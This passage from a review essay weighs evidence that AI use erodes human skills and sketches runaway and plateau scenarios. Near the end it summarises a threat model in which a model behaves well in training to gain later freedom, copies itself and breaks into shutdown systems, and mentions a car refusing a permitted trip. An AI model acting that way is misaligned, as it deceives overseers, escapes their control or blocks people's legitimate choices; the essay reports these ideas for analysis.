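Other designs have improved learning. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, 274 people practised mathematics with help written by ChatGPT, help written by human tutors, or no help. Learning gains were 17 per cent with ChatGPT's help and about 2 per cent with none. The difference between ChatGPT and the human tutors was not statistically significant. Outperforming no help is a weaker test than the one in the Turkish study, where students at least had a textbook. Cash and colleagues also mention preliminary evidence that people write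 better after studying AI-written examples. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* found that AI mentoring which refused to supply answers could help disadvantaged students manage their own learning.

Microsoft's *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025), a research review, likewise attributes the harm to critical thinking to general-purpose chatbots without such safeguards. Most students have chatbots of this kind, and the quickest way to use one is to ask for the answer. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, people asked for AI help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once it was no longer available. FutureEd cites an Anthropic report that many college students appear to use AI to get answers.

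*Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026), a study of students' habits, found that responsible use did not automatically come with more years at university or more experience of AI. Its explanation is that students need judgement to decide when to do the work themselves, and they may be losing the practice that develops it. Software could make some of these decisions for them. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that feedback about users' own thinking makes them offload less to an AI assistant, though that doesn't necessarily mean they learn more.

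### Doctors who already had the skill

Deskilling, the loss of an acquired skill through lack of practice, is harder to study than learning because participants must already have the skill. Endoscopists are a useful case. During a colonoscopy, they search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can now mark suspicious spots on the screen as they look.

A 2025 Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four centres introduced an AI system. HMP Global Learning Network reports that doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of these colonoscopies before the change and 22.4 per cent after it. The confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Cash and colleagues add that the comparison covered three months on either side of the change, and that doctors in the later period had AI for only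 some patients.

All the doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to The Hospitalist. Their experience makes the result surprising, but it is also a reason to doubt that they had forgotten how to find adenomas, since three months is a short time to lose such a well-practised skill. Budzyń and colleagues wrote of an effect on "endoscopist behaviour". Doctors who had grown used to a machine pointing things out may have searched less carefully without it.

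The study also had no comparison group of doctors who never got AI, so a change in patients or workload could have lowered the detection rate. The fall was larger in centres that started with higher detection rates. The researchers did not expect this, but unusually high rates often drop back by chance.

A Norwegian trial found no deskilling. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped using it. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

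| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with up to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after AI than before it. The researchers had expected the less experienced doctors to keep some of their improvement, but that didn't happen. Three of those seven doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, so this group's result is less certain than the totals suggest.

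The two studies can both be right. The margin of error for the experienced Norwegian doctors still allows a moderate decline. These doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, and people are unlikely to become dependent on a tool that makes no difference to their work. The Norwegian count also leaves out most adenomas of 5 millimetres or less, so it could miss a decline in a doctor's ability to notice the smallest growths. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, much of the benefit of AI came from adenomas of that size.

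There is even some evidence that AI can help build this skill. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that trainees who had learned with AI later performed better colonoscopies, but the study was retrospective and covered only six doctors. Sánchez treats the Polish result as a signal that needs further testing, but does not weigh it against the Norwegian trial. Given both results, lasting deskilling among experienced doctors is possible but unproven.

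Losing a skill is not always a problem. Transformer's *No, ChatGPT isn't 'making us stupid'* argues that relying on Google Maps has no inherent downside if its directions are always available and rarely wrong. The condition of constant availability did not hold for the Polish patients whose doctors worked without AI.

### Core cognitive capacities

A fall in core capacities would be more serious than a loss of skill at particular tasks, such as writing essays, solving fraction problems or finding polyps, because it would also affect tasks that people had never handed to a machine. *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab, seems to come closest to showing such a fall. The researchers recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays. Nguyen (2025), in *Are AI Tools Changing How Our Brains Process Information?*, explains that one group used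 ChatGPT, another used a search engine and the third had no tools. After several sessions, the ChatGPT group wrote without tools and the group without tools switched to ChatGPT.

People using ChatGPT had the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely activity in different parts of the brain is linked. *PAUSE* notes that they also had trouble recalling what they had written and felt the least ownership of it, and that some effects persisted when they later wrote unaided. Kosmyna and colleagues called this reduced engagement "cognitive debt".

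Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, recommended a more conservative interpretation. One good reason is that only 18 people remained in the last session (*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, 2026), and they were split between those who switched from ChatGPT to writing unaided and those who switched the other way. The former ChatGPT users had also had less practice writing the study's essays unaided, which could explain why they were less engaged when they had to.

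A more basic problem is that the brain measure doesn't show what the same person could do unaided. Weaker connectivity during a task suggests that the brain is doing less work, or different work, and anyone who lets ChatGPT write an essay is doing less work. To find out whether ChatGPT had reduced people's working memory or reasoning, researchers would have to test those abilities directly, before and after people used it. Poor recall of an essay that a machine largely wrote is a failure to learn its contents, not a sign of damaged memory.

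A survey by Lee and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft is even further from measuring ability. They asked 319 people in jobs ranging from social work to programming to describe three times they had used AI at work and how much critical thinking each involved. Across more than 900 examples, people who trusted the AI more reported less critical thinking. Al-Sibai (2025), in *Study Finds That People Who Entrust Tasks to AI Are Losing Critical Thinking Skills*, presented this self-reported difference as a loss of skill.

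The survey did not test anyone's skill. People who barely check an AI's summary of a routine meeting may think as well as ever about a contract, and trusting AI with tasks it does reliably can be good judgement. Lee and colleagues warned that automation can leave people's judgement "atrophied and unprepared" for the exceptional case, but one round of self-reports can't test whether lack of practice has that effect.

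Cash and three fellow psychologists reviewed the evidence in mid-2026 and treated skills separately from core capacities such as working memory. They expect people who hand a whole task to AI to lose the skill or never acquire it. But they consider core capacities "stubbornly resistant to substantial change", mainly because of research into brain training. People who practise a memory exercise get better at it but hardly improve at anything else, and what little change occurs seems to come from using the same mental resources more efficiently. If extra practice can't enlarge working memory, a lack of practice may not shrink it.

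This argument is reassuring but indirect. Brain training adds exercises to a life already full of mental work, whereas heavy use of AI would take mental work away, and their effects might not mirror each other. Cash and colleagues acknowledge that schooling is associated with modest changes in core capacities, and they leave open whether years of offloading, or offloading in early childhood, could have a similar effect. *A Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) is more pessimistic and suggests that habitual offloading may deplete cognitive reserve, the brain's ability to keep working well despite ageing or damage. That too is an extrapolation, since chatbots have been in wide use for only four years.

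### Effects over years

The immediate loss in unaided performance is fairly well established. Students in Turkey, programmers and online volunteers all did worse on their own after AI had done some of their practice for them. Each experiment assigned participants at random, so the AI is the likely cause. The result held across different generations of model, from one that got half its answers wrong to one that had the solutions in advance.

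How long the loss lasts is much less clear. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by Barcaui in which undergraduates showed a lasting drop in performance after coursework with AI. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which pools many earlier studies, found no significant link between the length of an intervention and its effect on learning. Length may make no difference, or too few of the studies may have been long enough to show one.

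No experiment has followed people through years of AI use or measured how such use affects their general ability. Part of the difficulty, according to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), is that controlled experiments can measure learning, but not at the scale on which people now use AI. Usage data cover that scale but record only what people do with AI, not what they are learning to do without it. The paper stresses that current evidence does not prove that AI is eroding learning at scale.

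A long experiment would also need a group that did without AI, and Shen and Tamkin had trouble keeping people away from it for an hour. Letting everyone use AI but varying the kind would be more practical. An education authority could randomly assign schools either an assistant that gives answers or one that gives only hints. It could then test the same pupils every year, without any assistant, on their school subjects, working memory and reasoning.

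Such a study would have to include young children. The students in the Turkish trial were teenagers and nearly everyone else in these experiments was an adult, so most of them had learned to read, calculate and concentrate before they ever used a chatbot. An adult who gets rusty at fractions can presumably relearn them quickly. But as Liu and colleagues point out, a child who never masters fractions can't go on to algebra, even though a calculator can do fractions.

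## Whether lost skills add up to a general decline

Scaruffi expected machines to reach the Turing Point, where they match people, partly because human abilities were already declining. In 2018, a robot that could cross a street without a traffic light seemed decades away, but Scaruffi expected the average person to lose that ability much sooner. He saw another sign of decline in speakers who can't give a talk when the computer fails to show their slides, although people had given talks without equipment for thousands of years.

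The computer scientist Jaron Lanier made a similar point about the Turing test in *Mindless Thought Experiments*. He wrote that if a judge can't tell the machine from the person, the machine may have become more like a human, or the human more like a computer. People already change their habits to improve the credit ratings that programs calculate for them, which makes simple databases look wise. In a book passage that The New Atlantis quotes, Lanier adds that people may have lowered their standards of intelligence until the machine seemed smart.

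Lowering a standard is different from losing an ability, and a change in standards is weak evidence of what people can do on their own. A reader of The New Atlantis objected that students who took Eliza, an early chatbot, for a therapist had read meaning into its replies, as listeners do in any conversation, and were no less intelligent for it. Standards can also rise. In *One Half of an Argument*, a reply to another of Lanier's essays, Kurzweil complained that people stop counting something as AI once a machine achieves it.

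### The argument as four premises

The fear of a general decline rests on four premises:

1. People hand over to machines whatever the machines do well enough.
2. Skills that people stop using fade, and newcomers never learn them.
3. The losses spread from particular skills to general ability.
4. Nothing offsets them.

People hand over a great deal, but more selectively than the first premise implies. In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) lists apps that pick songs and romantic partners, and chatbots that draft students' assignments. In a survey Krook cites, however, people were willing to rely on a chatbot for advice about tax, tenancy and traffic law but not divorce. The experiments with students and programmers support the second premise for newcomers. The evidence that established skills fade is weaker because the Polish and Norwegian studies of doctors have conflicting results.

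Scaruffi's case for the third premise starts from navigation. People who explore build cognitive maps, the psychologist Edward Tolman's 1948 term for the mental layouts animals use to find their way. If all thinking draws on physical metaphors, as the linguist George Lakoff holds, a brain without such maps might be unable to follow a novel or discover a scientific theory. Each step of this argument is speculative. Drivers who always follow their phones still learn the layout of their home, office and supermarket, and core capacities such as working memory seem hard to change.

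Ability could still decline without any such spread. Someone who can no longer calculate, navigate, write or argue unaided can do less than before, even with an undamaged memory. But anyone who adds up lost skills also has to count new ones, so this version of the argument depends on the fourth premise.

### A skill that fades without practice

A small model helps to show how far a single skill might fall. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are not estimates for any real skill. The skill S runs from 0 to 1 and decays at 20 per cent a year, while practice restores it. If p is the share of the old practice that a person keeps, then:

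dS/dt = 0.2 × (p − S)

Someone who keeps all the practice stays at full skill. Someone who outsources half of it gradually declines towards half skill, passing 68 per cent after five years and 57 per cent after ten. The decline levels off at half because a weaker skill loses less each year, so half the practice is enough to maintain it. If the person returned to full practice from that level, the skill would recover to 82 per cent in five years.

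Real people may not keep their practice constant, because a weaker skill makes outsourcing more attractive. Suppose a person starts by outsourcing a share q of their practice, then outsources another b percentage points for each percentage point of skill lost. The table shows the skill that remains when q is 10 per cent.

| Further outsourcing per point lost (b) | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | In the end |
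|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94% | 91% | 90% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 92% | 87% | 83% | 80% |
| 0.8 | 91% | 84% | 72% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 87% | 66% | 12% | 0% |

The skill levels off above zero if q + b is less than 1, because even a person with no skill left would still do some of the work unaided and so start to relearn it. If q + b is 1 or more, the person stops practising altogether before the skill can level off. Someone who begins by outsourcing half the practice therefore loses the whole skill if b is 0.5 or more. Researchers who tested people after five years would struggle to tell the harmless cases in the table from the disastrous one, and most experiments with AI have lasted hours.

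More detailed published models behave similarly. In *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026), people rely on AI more when it outperforms them and lose skill when they don't practise, and their starting skill and reliance determine where they end up. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) also finds two stable outcomes, and adds that the worse one can be irreversible. In its equations, people learn in proportion to the skill they already have, so someone with almost none can't relearn it even after the AI is gone.

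The idea that a person cannot regain a lost skill is too pessimistic, because every child learns to read from nothing. But children have teachers who can read, and a whole society could lose its last experts, so irreversible loss is more plausible for a society than for one person.

### Fewer experts and less shared knowledge

Much of what experts know never gets into a textbook, and novices learn it by working beside them. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models an economy that grows because its best experts each train several novices. In the model, automating entry-level work raises output immediately but can slow later growth if it moves novices away from the best experts, even if firms hire as many novices as before. Technology that brought more novices to the best experts would speed up growth, so the effect depends on how firms rearrange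 the work.

A society could also lose rare knowledge because people stop looking for it. Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, simulated a community of 25 people and represented the truth as a bell-shaped curve, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. In each round, a person can pay full price for a sample from the whole curve, pay less for an AI-made sample that comes only from the middle, or do nothing. The latest 100 samples make up public knowledge, and Peterson measured its distance from the truth on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (no overlap).

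After nine generations, the distance between public knowledge and the truth was 0.09 if AI samples cost the same as full ones, 0.22 if they were 20 per cent cheaper and 0.40 if they were half the price. Peterson says the 20 per cent discount left public knowledge 2.3 times further from the truth and the 50 per cent discount 3.2 times further, although 0.40 is more than four times 0.09.

The people in this simulation can notice that rare knowledge has become valuable and pay for it, and the faster they notice, the less they lose. The loss keeps growing only if each new generation mistakes the narrowed range of ideas for the full range and searches only within it. Without that turnover, rare ideas become rarer, but the loss eventually stops growing. The loss is also small if AI leaves out only the rarest ideas. To see how narrow real models' answers were, Peterson had two small models list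 twenty languages, 100 times each. The lists mentioned Italian 508 times and a sign language once, although slightly more people use sign languages than speak Italian. Newer models might do better, and a user could ask for less obvious answers.

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, describe a collapse of general knowledge caused by reduced effort. A good decision requires both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. A doctor who puts effort into a hard case learns about both. The doctor benefits directly from solving the case, while the small addition to general knowledge mostly benefits others. When an AI agent gives good advice on the case, the doctor loses much of the reason to make that effort, and no one gains the general knowledge it would have produced.

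In simplified notation, the stock of general knowledge X changes from one period to the next like this:

next X = 1 / (D + 1/(X + E))

E is how much people's efforts add, and D is how quickly changes in the world make old knowledge obsolete. With D at 0.1 and E at 5, X stays at 5. If AI cuts E to 2 and nothing else changes, X falls to about 3.6 and stays there. X collapses completely only if E keeps falling as X falls. This happens in the full model because people who lack the general knowledge to apply advice on a particular case get little use from it, and then have less reason to learn about the case themselves. This is the same feedback as in the table above, but for a whole community instead of one person.

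Acemoglu and colleagues prove that a community can become trapped at zero knowledge only if people's effort to learn responds very strongly to the reward for learning. Near the point of collapse, a 10 per cent fall in that reward would have to cut effort by more than a third. If effort is less sensitive than that, general knowledge grows back even from a small remnant. Better sharing of what people learn always helps, but more accurate AI can help people at first and harm them beyond some level, because it makes the trap harder to avoid when effort is sensitive enough.

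Nobody knows whether real professions meet that condition. Kallel and El Louadi (2026) point out in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* that the paper doesn't estimate how sensitive effort is, and they expect it to vary. Doctors, lawyers and engineers have licences and reputations to protect, which gives them a reason to keep learning even when a machine answers well. The best field evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions in public. Questions there fell by about a quarter, relative to comparable sites, in the six months after ChatGPT appeared. Kallel and El Louadi accept this as a sign that people were sharing less, but add that the same reasoning may have moved to private chats and company wikis.

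Their most important objection is that AI can add to general knowledge. They cite AlphaFold's predictions of protein structures, and the mathematical proofs of 2026 are even clearer examples. Acemoglu and colleagues allow for this in an extension of their model, where collapse leaves some general knowledge instead of none. This is a good objection to the claim that the world will lose knowledge, but a weaker one to the claim that people will lose ability, because a machine's proof makes people more capable only if some of them study it.

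Robbins objects in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that the model's cohorts are all identical and its generations never overlap, and argues that overlap would change the results about stability. Old people who remember how to do something can teach it after their children have stopped bothering with it. This would slow a collapse, but only while the young still want to learn.

Based on the model, MIT Stone Center's summary recommends a temporary moratorium on AI agents while people rebuild the stock of knowledge, then a permanent cap on the agents' accuracy. Kallel and El Louadi doubt that any developer would make its own product worse or that governments could agree on a limit. They prefer the model's other remedy, better ways to pool what people learn. A moratorium would be hard to justify on this model alone, because nobody has measured its key quantity.

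### Institutions that prefer machine decisions

So far, people have chosen how much to outsource, but Krook expects institutions to take away that choice. As machines make faster and better decisions, employers and public bodies will resist human ones, and people will lose the skill of deciding because nobody lets them use it. Krook compares the result to a conservatorship, in which a judge gives a guardian control over the life of someone who can't manage alone. The singer Britney Spears lived under one for thirteen years while performing on world tours.

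This can happen even if the machines are well designed and not hostile. Krook cites insurance data showing that Waymo's driverless cars had 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers, and imagines a car that refuses to take its owner to a friend's birthday party in heavy rain because the trip is unsafe. Each such refusal could be sensible. In the skill model, an institution like this sets the outsourced share close to 100 per cent, and the skill fades however much the person values it.

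Krook assumes this preference instead of demonstrating it. Most of the examples are individuals who choose an app or a chatbot for convenience, and courts treat conservatorship as a last resort. Institutions can also protect skills, as when a school holds exams without AI. Spitz (2026), a futurist who fears human "superstupidity" as much as machine superintelligence, also offers a warning without data. But Spitz makes the useful point that people could stop making decisions once AI handles complex systems better than they do, even if it hasn't reached human level.

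### Writing, calculators and satellite navigation

Fears of this kind are very old. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warned that writing would make learners forgetful. Peterson mentions Yeh Meng-te, a twelfth-century scholar who complained that the spread of books had led people to memorise less and repeat errors. Kallel and El Louadi argue that people should be sceptical of the next such alarm because so many have proved false. In their view, writing extended human memory, printing brought knowledge to the masses, and calculators raised the standard of work expected of mathematicians.

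The skills may well have declined. Scaruffi thinks illiterate people have better memories than literate ones, but denies that literacy made anyone less intelligent. Nobody tested Greek memories before and after writing spread, so the comparison can't be checked for ancient Greece. The gains from literacy are easier to see. A reader can follow an argument hundreds of pages long and learn from someone who died centuries ago, and a lawyer or historian who reads well has skills that no purely oral culture could teach.

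Calculators fit the same pattern. Digital tools may have weakened Norwegian conscripts' arithmetic, but an engineer who no longer does long division by hand has more time to design bridges. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that the pooled research on calculators and other earlier technologies conflicts with the first findings on generative AI. This could be because the technologies differ, or because researchers have only had time to run short, narrow experiments on AI.

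Satellite navigation is a less reassuring precedent, because drivers who follow spoken directions don't go on to harder navigation the way people who stop doing sums can go on to algebra. They save time and travel more easily, but whether their total ability grows depends on how they use that time.

Specialisation has also hidden many losses of skill. Peterson observes that traditional hunter-gatherers could identify thousands of plants, while most people today know a few dozen. Botanists still have that knowledge, so society has kept it. But society will keep it only if some people continue to practise, and AI could tempt botanists to stop too.

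These precedents suggest that a lost skill does little harm when people move on to harder work that the tool can't do. Kallel and El Louadi think AI might break the pattern because it draws conclusions, whereas earlier tools mainly stored or transmitted them. That distinction is not absolute, since a calculator also replaces a step of reasoning. A chatbot differs more in its breadth, because it can do the algebra that a calculator left to the student and then write the explanation. *AI as Part of Self* (2026) also accepts that earlier tools mostly reorganised mental work, but warns that AI could produce a "hollowed mind", in a person who still looks productive but can no longer direct the tools.

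How far the history of writing and calculators is reassuring therefore depends on how AI develops. If AI plateaus unevenly and stays weak at judgement, people can move on to work that requires judgement, and practising it could make up for much of what they lose elsewhere. If machines outperform people at everything, people will have no harder work to move on to, and that history is a poor guide.

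### The person and the tool as one mind

Perhaps we should measure people's abilities with their tools rather than without them. In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed the extended-mind thesis, which holds that an external object can be part of someone's mind under the right conditions. On this view, a man who writes an address in a notebook he always carries still knows the address, and testing him without the notebook measures only part of his mind.

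*AI as IA* (2025) applies the idea to moral advice. A man called Theodore has an AI adviser with him everywhere and always accepts its advice without hesitation. If the adviser is an extension of Theodore's mind, then he is reasoning about ethics whenever it does, and his ability to do so has not declined.

But Theodore meets the conditions only because he is credulous. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* argues that AI fails the classic test because users shouldn't automatically endorse its output the way they would an entry in their own notebook. They have to judge when to trust it, which takes some of the skill they have outsourced. Clark sees the problem too, and according to *Doom Researching* (2026), he recommends "extended cognitive hygiene", habits of checking that keep outside help from degrading a person's own thinking.

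Philosophers have disputed the thesis since it first appeared. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) argues that the dispute doesn't have to be settled for practical purposes. Even if an AI only supports someone's reasoning from outside, a company that restricts or alters the AI disrupts that reasoning. Most people use an AI that a company can change overnight, unlike a notebook, which belongs to its owner.

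*What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) distinguishes two reasons why a person's performance may drop when an AI is withdrawn. The person may only be missing a useful tool, or may have changed through using it. Suppose that someone scored 60 on a task before ever using AI and 85 with it. If they score 60 after the AI is gone, they are only missing the tool. If they score 45, they have probably lost skill as well, and would be worse off than someone who had never had AI. Comparing the 45 only with the 85 would exaggerate the damage.

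A tool can be part of a mind even if it might fail, since brains also fail through illness, tiredness and age. But brains fail one at a time, while an AI that millions of people use can break down, or give the same bad advice, for all of them on the same day. People who had kept their skills would then be the only backup. The extended-mind reply is a good reason to worry less about lost skills while the tools work, but people can still do less without them.

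### Raising human ability instead

People might also try to raise their own intelligence. Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, models what they would need to keep level with AI that improves exponentially. If H is the capacity of a natural brain, k is AI's growth rate and t is the time since AI drew level, the extra capacity that people need is:

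H × (e^(kt) − 1)

If AI started at the level of one human brain and doubled every year, a person would need one extra brain's worth of capacity to keep up after one year, 31 after five and 1,023 after ten. Any technology that added a fixed amount each year would soon fall behind.

Kitamura compares brain-machine interfaces with brain organoids. An interface connects the brain to a computer, which can be as large as engineers can make it, but the need for consent limits its use. Kitamura assumes that the brain itself has to do the thinking that makes a decision the person's own, and it can exchange only as much information with the computer as it can process. Beyond that point, the computer is in effect deciding for the person. An organoid, which is tissue grown from stem cells, would avoid this limit by adding biological capacity, but a larger organoid carries a greater risk of changing who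 the person is.

Kitamura favours a combination because it needs less added tissue than organoids alone for the same total capacity. Yet the combination gets past the consent limit only by adding more tissue, so the risk to identity would keep rising as AI improved. The model is also purely theoretical and includes no data from real implants. It assumes engineering will be advanced enough that both technologies could grow without limit.

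The task would be far easier in a limited singularity. If AI levelled off at twice the capacity of a human brain, a person would need only one extra brain's worth of capacity to match it permanently.

Kurzweil's merger of people and machines would end the race, but it faces the same bottleneck, since a faster computer doesn't help a brain take in more information. *AI as IA* also raises the possibility that brain-computer interfaces won't work as well as promised. If they did enhance a mind a millionfold, as Kurzweil predicts, the biological part would contribute about a millionth of the total. The brain would then have very little left to practise on, and calling the result human intelligence would require something like the extended-mind thesis.

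## What each scenario implies for people and for risk

The singularity and the limited singularity describe the graph's line for machine intelligence, while human intellectual decline describes the line for human intelligence. AI growth can therefore run away or level off while people's own abilities rise, fall or hold steady, which makes six combinations.

| | Human ability holds steady | Human ability falls | People enhance their abilities |
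|---|---|---|---|
| AI runs away | Machines pass people once and the gap keeps growing, as Good described. | Machines pass people slightly sooner, and fewer people can follow or correct what the machines do. | People become more capable but still fall behind, unless their gains compound as quickly as AI's. Kurzweil's merger is meant to achieve that. |
| AI levels off near human level | People and machines stay comparable and divide the work by cost and by type of task. | Machines that have stopped improving can still overtake people, which is one version of Scaruffi's Turing Point. | People keep their lead or regain it, and a modest enhancement may be enough to hold it permanently. |

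A society can also be in two columns at once, as Japan was when its weakest readers declined and its strongest did not.

### When the lines would cross

Simple arithmetic shows how much each line matters, but it requires a ratio scale, on which "four times as able" has a definite meaning. No measure of general intelligence provides one, so the arithmetic has to use something countable, such as the number of insurance claims a person or a machine can assess correctly in a day.

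Suppose people start four times ahead and stay at that level, while AI grows at a continuous 50 per cent a year. AI draws level after:

ln(4) / 0.50 = 2.77 years

If human ability also falls by a continuous 1 per cent a year, the two rates add together:

ln(4) / (0.50 + 0.01) = 2.72 years

The decline brings the crossing forward by about three weeks. Now suppose that AI stalls at 80 per cent of the original human level. If people hold steady, it never catches up. If they decline by 1 per cent a year, the lines cross after:

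ln(1/0.8) / 0.01 = 22.3 years

If AI stalls at 95 per cent of the initial human level, human intelligence declines to meet it after five years. If AI stalls at 50 per cent, this takes 69 years. Human decline therefore determines which is ahead only if AI stalls below the initial human level.

In every scenario, human decline would make it harder for people to check and correct machines. Suppose an AI assesses 1,000 claims and gets 20 wrong. A reviewer who catches 90 per cent of the mistakes lets two through, while one who catches 60 per cent lets eight through. For the weaker reviewer to let only two through, the AI would have to cut its mistakes from 20 to five. A loss of reviewing skill can therefore cancel out a large improvement in the AI. In Shen and Tamkin's study, AI users fell furthest behind in finding errors. If AI growth runs away, even an excellent reviewer will eventually face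 work that nobody can follow, so human skill would delay a loss of control but not prevent it.

### If AI runs away

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes the scientific, technological and political changes of 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years. On that timetable, the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and far riskier.

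If everything sped up equally, history would take the same course in less time. But people can't think ten times faster, and elections and treaty negotiations would still follow their usual schedules. Forethought compares this to living through the same century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

Forethought estimates that making a century of progress in a decade would take about 600 times as much research effort by the end of the decade, or perhaps 10,000 times as much after accounting for slow experiments and scarce equipment. It conservatively projects that AI research effort will grow ten-million-fold in the decade after it matches the human total. That is far more than either estimate requires, provided that abundant AI thinking can make up for most shortages of experiments. Forecasters of AI progress disagree about whether it can.

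People could lose control of AI during such a period. Developers now correct a model by penalising behaviour they don't like when they see it. This fails once they can no longer recognise bad behaviour, or if a model behaves well in training only because it expects more freedom later. Forethought warns that by the time anyone noticed, such a model might have copied itself widely and broken into the systems meant to shut it down.

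Even a perfectly obedient AI could give its owner dangerous power. A dictator today depends on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order, but an automated army would obey. Forethought expects that people will be able to seize power with AI's help before AI can seize it alone, because someone who already has some power starts with an advantage.

Accelerating growth also enlarges a lead. Suppose two developers are on the same curve, one of them half a year behind. If growth is exponential, with r = 1 in the growth equation and the same starting values as before, the leader is always 1.65 times as capable as the follower. If r is 1.5, the leader is 2.25 times as capable after one year, four times after a year and a half, and 12 times after 1.8 years, even though the follower hasn't slowed down.

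Some agreements to share the gains from AI are possible only before the race is decided. A country that doesn't know whether it will win may prefer a guaranteed fifth of the gains to a one-in-five chance of all of them. Once it has won, it has little reason to share.

Forethought expects that the same growth could bring much better medicine and far higher incomes, and it does not treat disaster as inevitable. It disagrees mainly with people who would leave every problem except control of AI to a future superintelligence, because some problems would arise before it existed and some solutions would no longer be available by then.

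### If AI levels off

A plateau would give people more time to decide, but many of the other problems would remain. For example, companies could still run more AIs even if no single AI became more capable. Forethought estimated in 2025 that the computing power available for running AI was growing 2.5-fold a year, and that AI of a given ability was becoming about ten times cheaper to run each year. Together, by that estimate, these trends multiplied the potential AI workforce by 25 a year.

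Suppose AI stopped improving when it could do the work of 100,000 human researchers. If only the supply of computing power kept growing, AI would match the world's roughly ten million researchers in five years. If both trends continued, it would take less than a year and a half. If a shortage of money or energy caused the plateau, it might slow this growth too, but a plateau in ability alone would not.

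Machines also don't have to surpass people to take their jobs. An employer who can get work of the same quality for a tenth of the wage has little reason to keep employing a person. If AI were near human level at everything, the people it replaced would have little work to move on to that was too hard for AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the effect on wages with a simplified model in which they rise at first as machines take over more tasks, then collapse before machines can do everything. In that model, workers would be better off if AI reached an uneven plateau early enough, but could be much worse off if it did so later.

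A plateau could spread power or concentrate it. In the Centre for Future Generations' Plateau scenario, developers compress the best models until they run on phones, and free alternatives keep prices low. In the Centre's Big AI scenario, agents are highly capable but still need human supervision, and a few companies control them so completely that, in one ending, even governments can't challenge those companies. Rivals can catch up with a model that has stopped improving, but that may not help them if the leading companies also own the chips and have most of the customers.

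People could also come to rely on machines that are worse than the experts they replaced. A town council that can't tell a sound drainage plan from one that only looks sound may buy the cheaper plan, from a firm that has replaced its engineers with AI. The streets flood five years later, by which time the engineers who would have noticed the fault have left the profession and nobody has trained others. This can happen even if AI hasn't reached human level, as long as buyers believe it has. Lawsuits and insurers give firms a reason to be careful where faults are obvious and someone is liable. They offer less protection in areas such as teaching, where a poor result may take years to show and has many possible causes.

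The Centre's Plateau scenario has a good ending and a bad one. In the good ending, AI shares crash in 2027, but tens of millions of people keep using cheap assistants and doctors learn to check the machines' advice. In the bad ending, a breakthrough makes agents much more reliable. A group then removes the safeguards from a freely available agent, and criminals use it to attack small companies and local governments. Because it starts with a breakthrough, the bad ending is partly a warning that a plateau may not last.

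### If people are no longer needed

People could lose influence over society without losing any of their abilities, which Kulveit and colleagues call gradual disempowerment. They argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well largely because they can't function without them. Pay for human labour makes up about 60 per cent of the US economy, and consumer spending about 70 per cent, so companies have to attract workers and sell things that people want. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can all refuse to cooperate. If AI did this work, people might keep their votes and legal rights, but governments could ignore them much more easily. States that live on oil revenue already have a milder form of this problem, because they depend less on taxes and so have less need to answer to their citizens.

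This can happen without any machine seeking power. It is enough that AI is cheaper or faster, and that organisations which refuse to use it lose out to those that do. The argument therefore applies to a plateau near human level as well as to runaway growth.

Human intellectual decline would speed up the process. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and companies to stop investing in skills that they think machines will take over, even before the machines can do the work. If students avoid auditing because it seems to have no future, firms will run short of auditors and have to automate sooner. Oversight also weakens. An official who has to approve thousands of AI decisions a day, in a field they have never worked in, can do little except accept them or ask another AI.

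Reversing this would be difficult even if most people wanted to. A tax authority that has lost its inspectors can't switch off its AI and immediately go back to collecting taxes without it. Solving one problem can also make another worse. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, it protects people from poverty but leaves them dependent on a state that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process, though they think people can still intervene.

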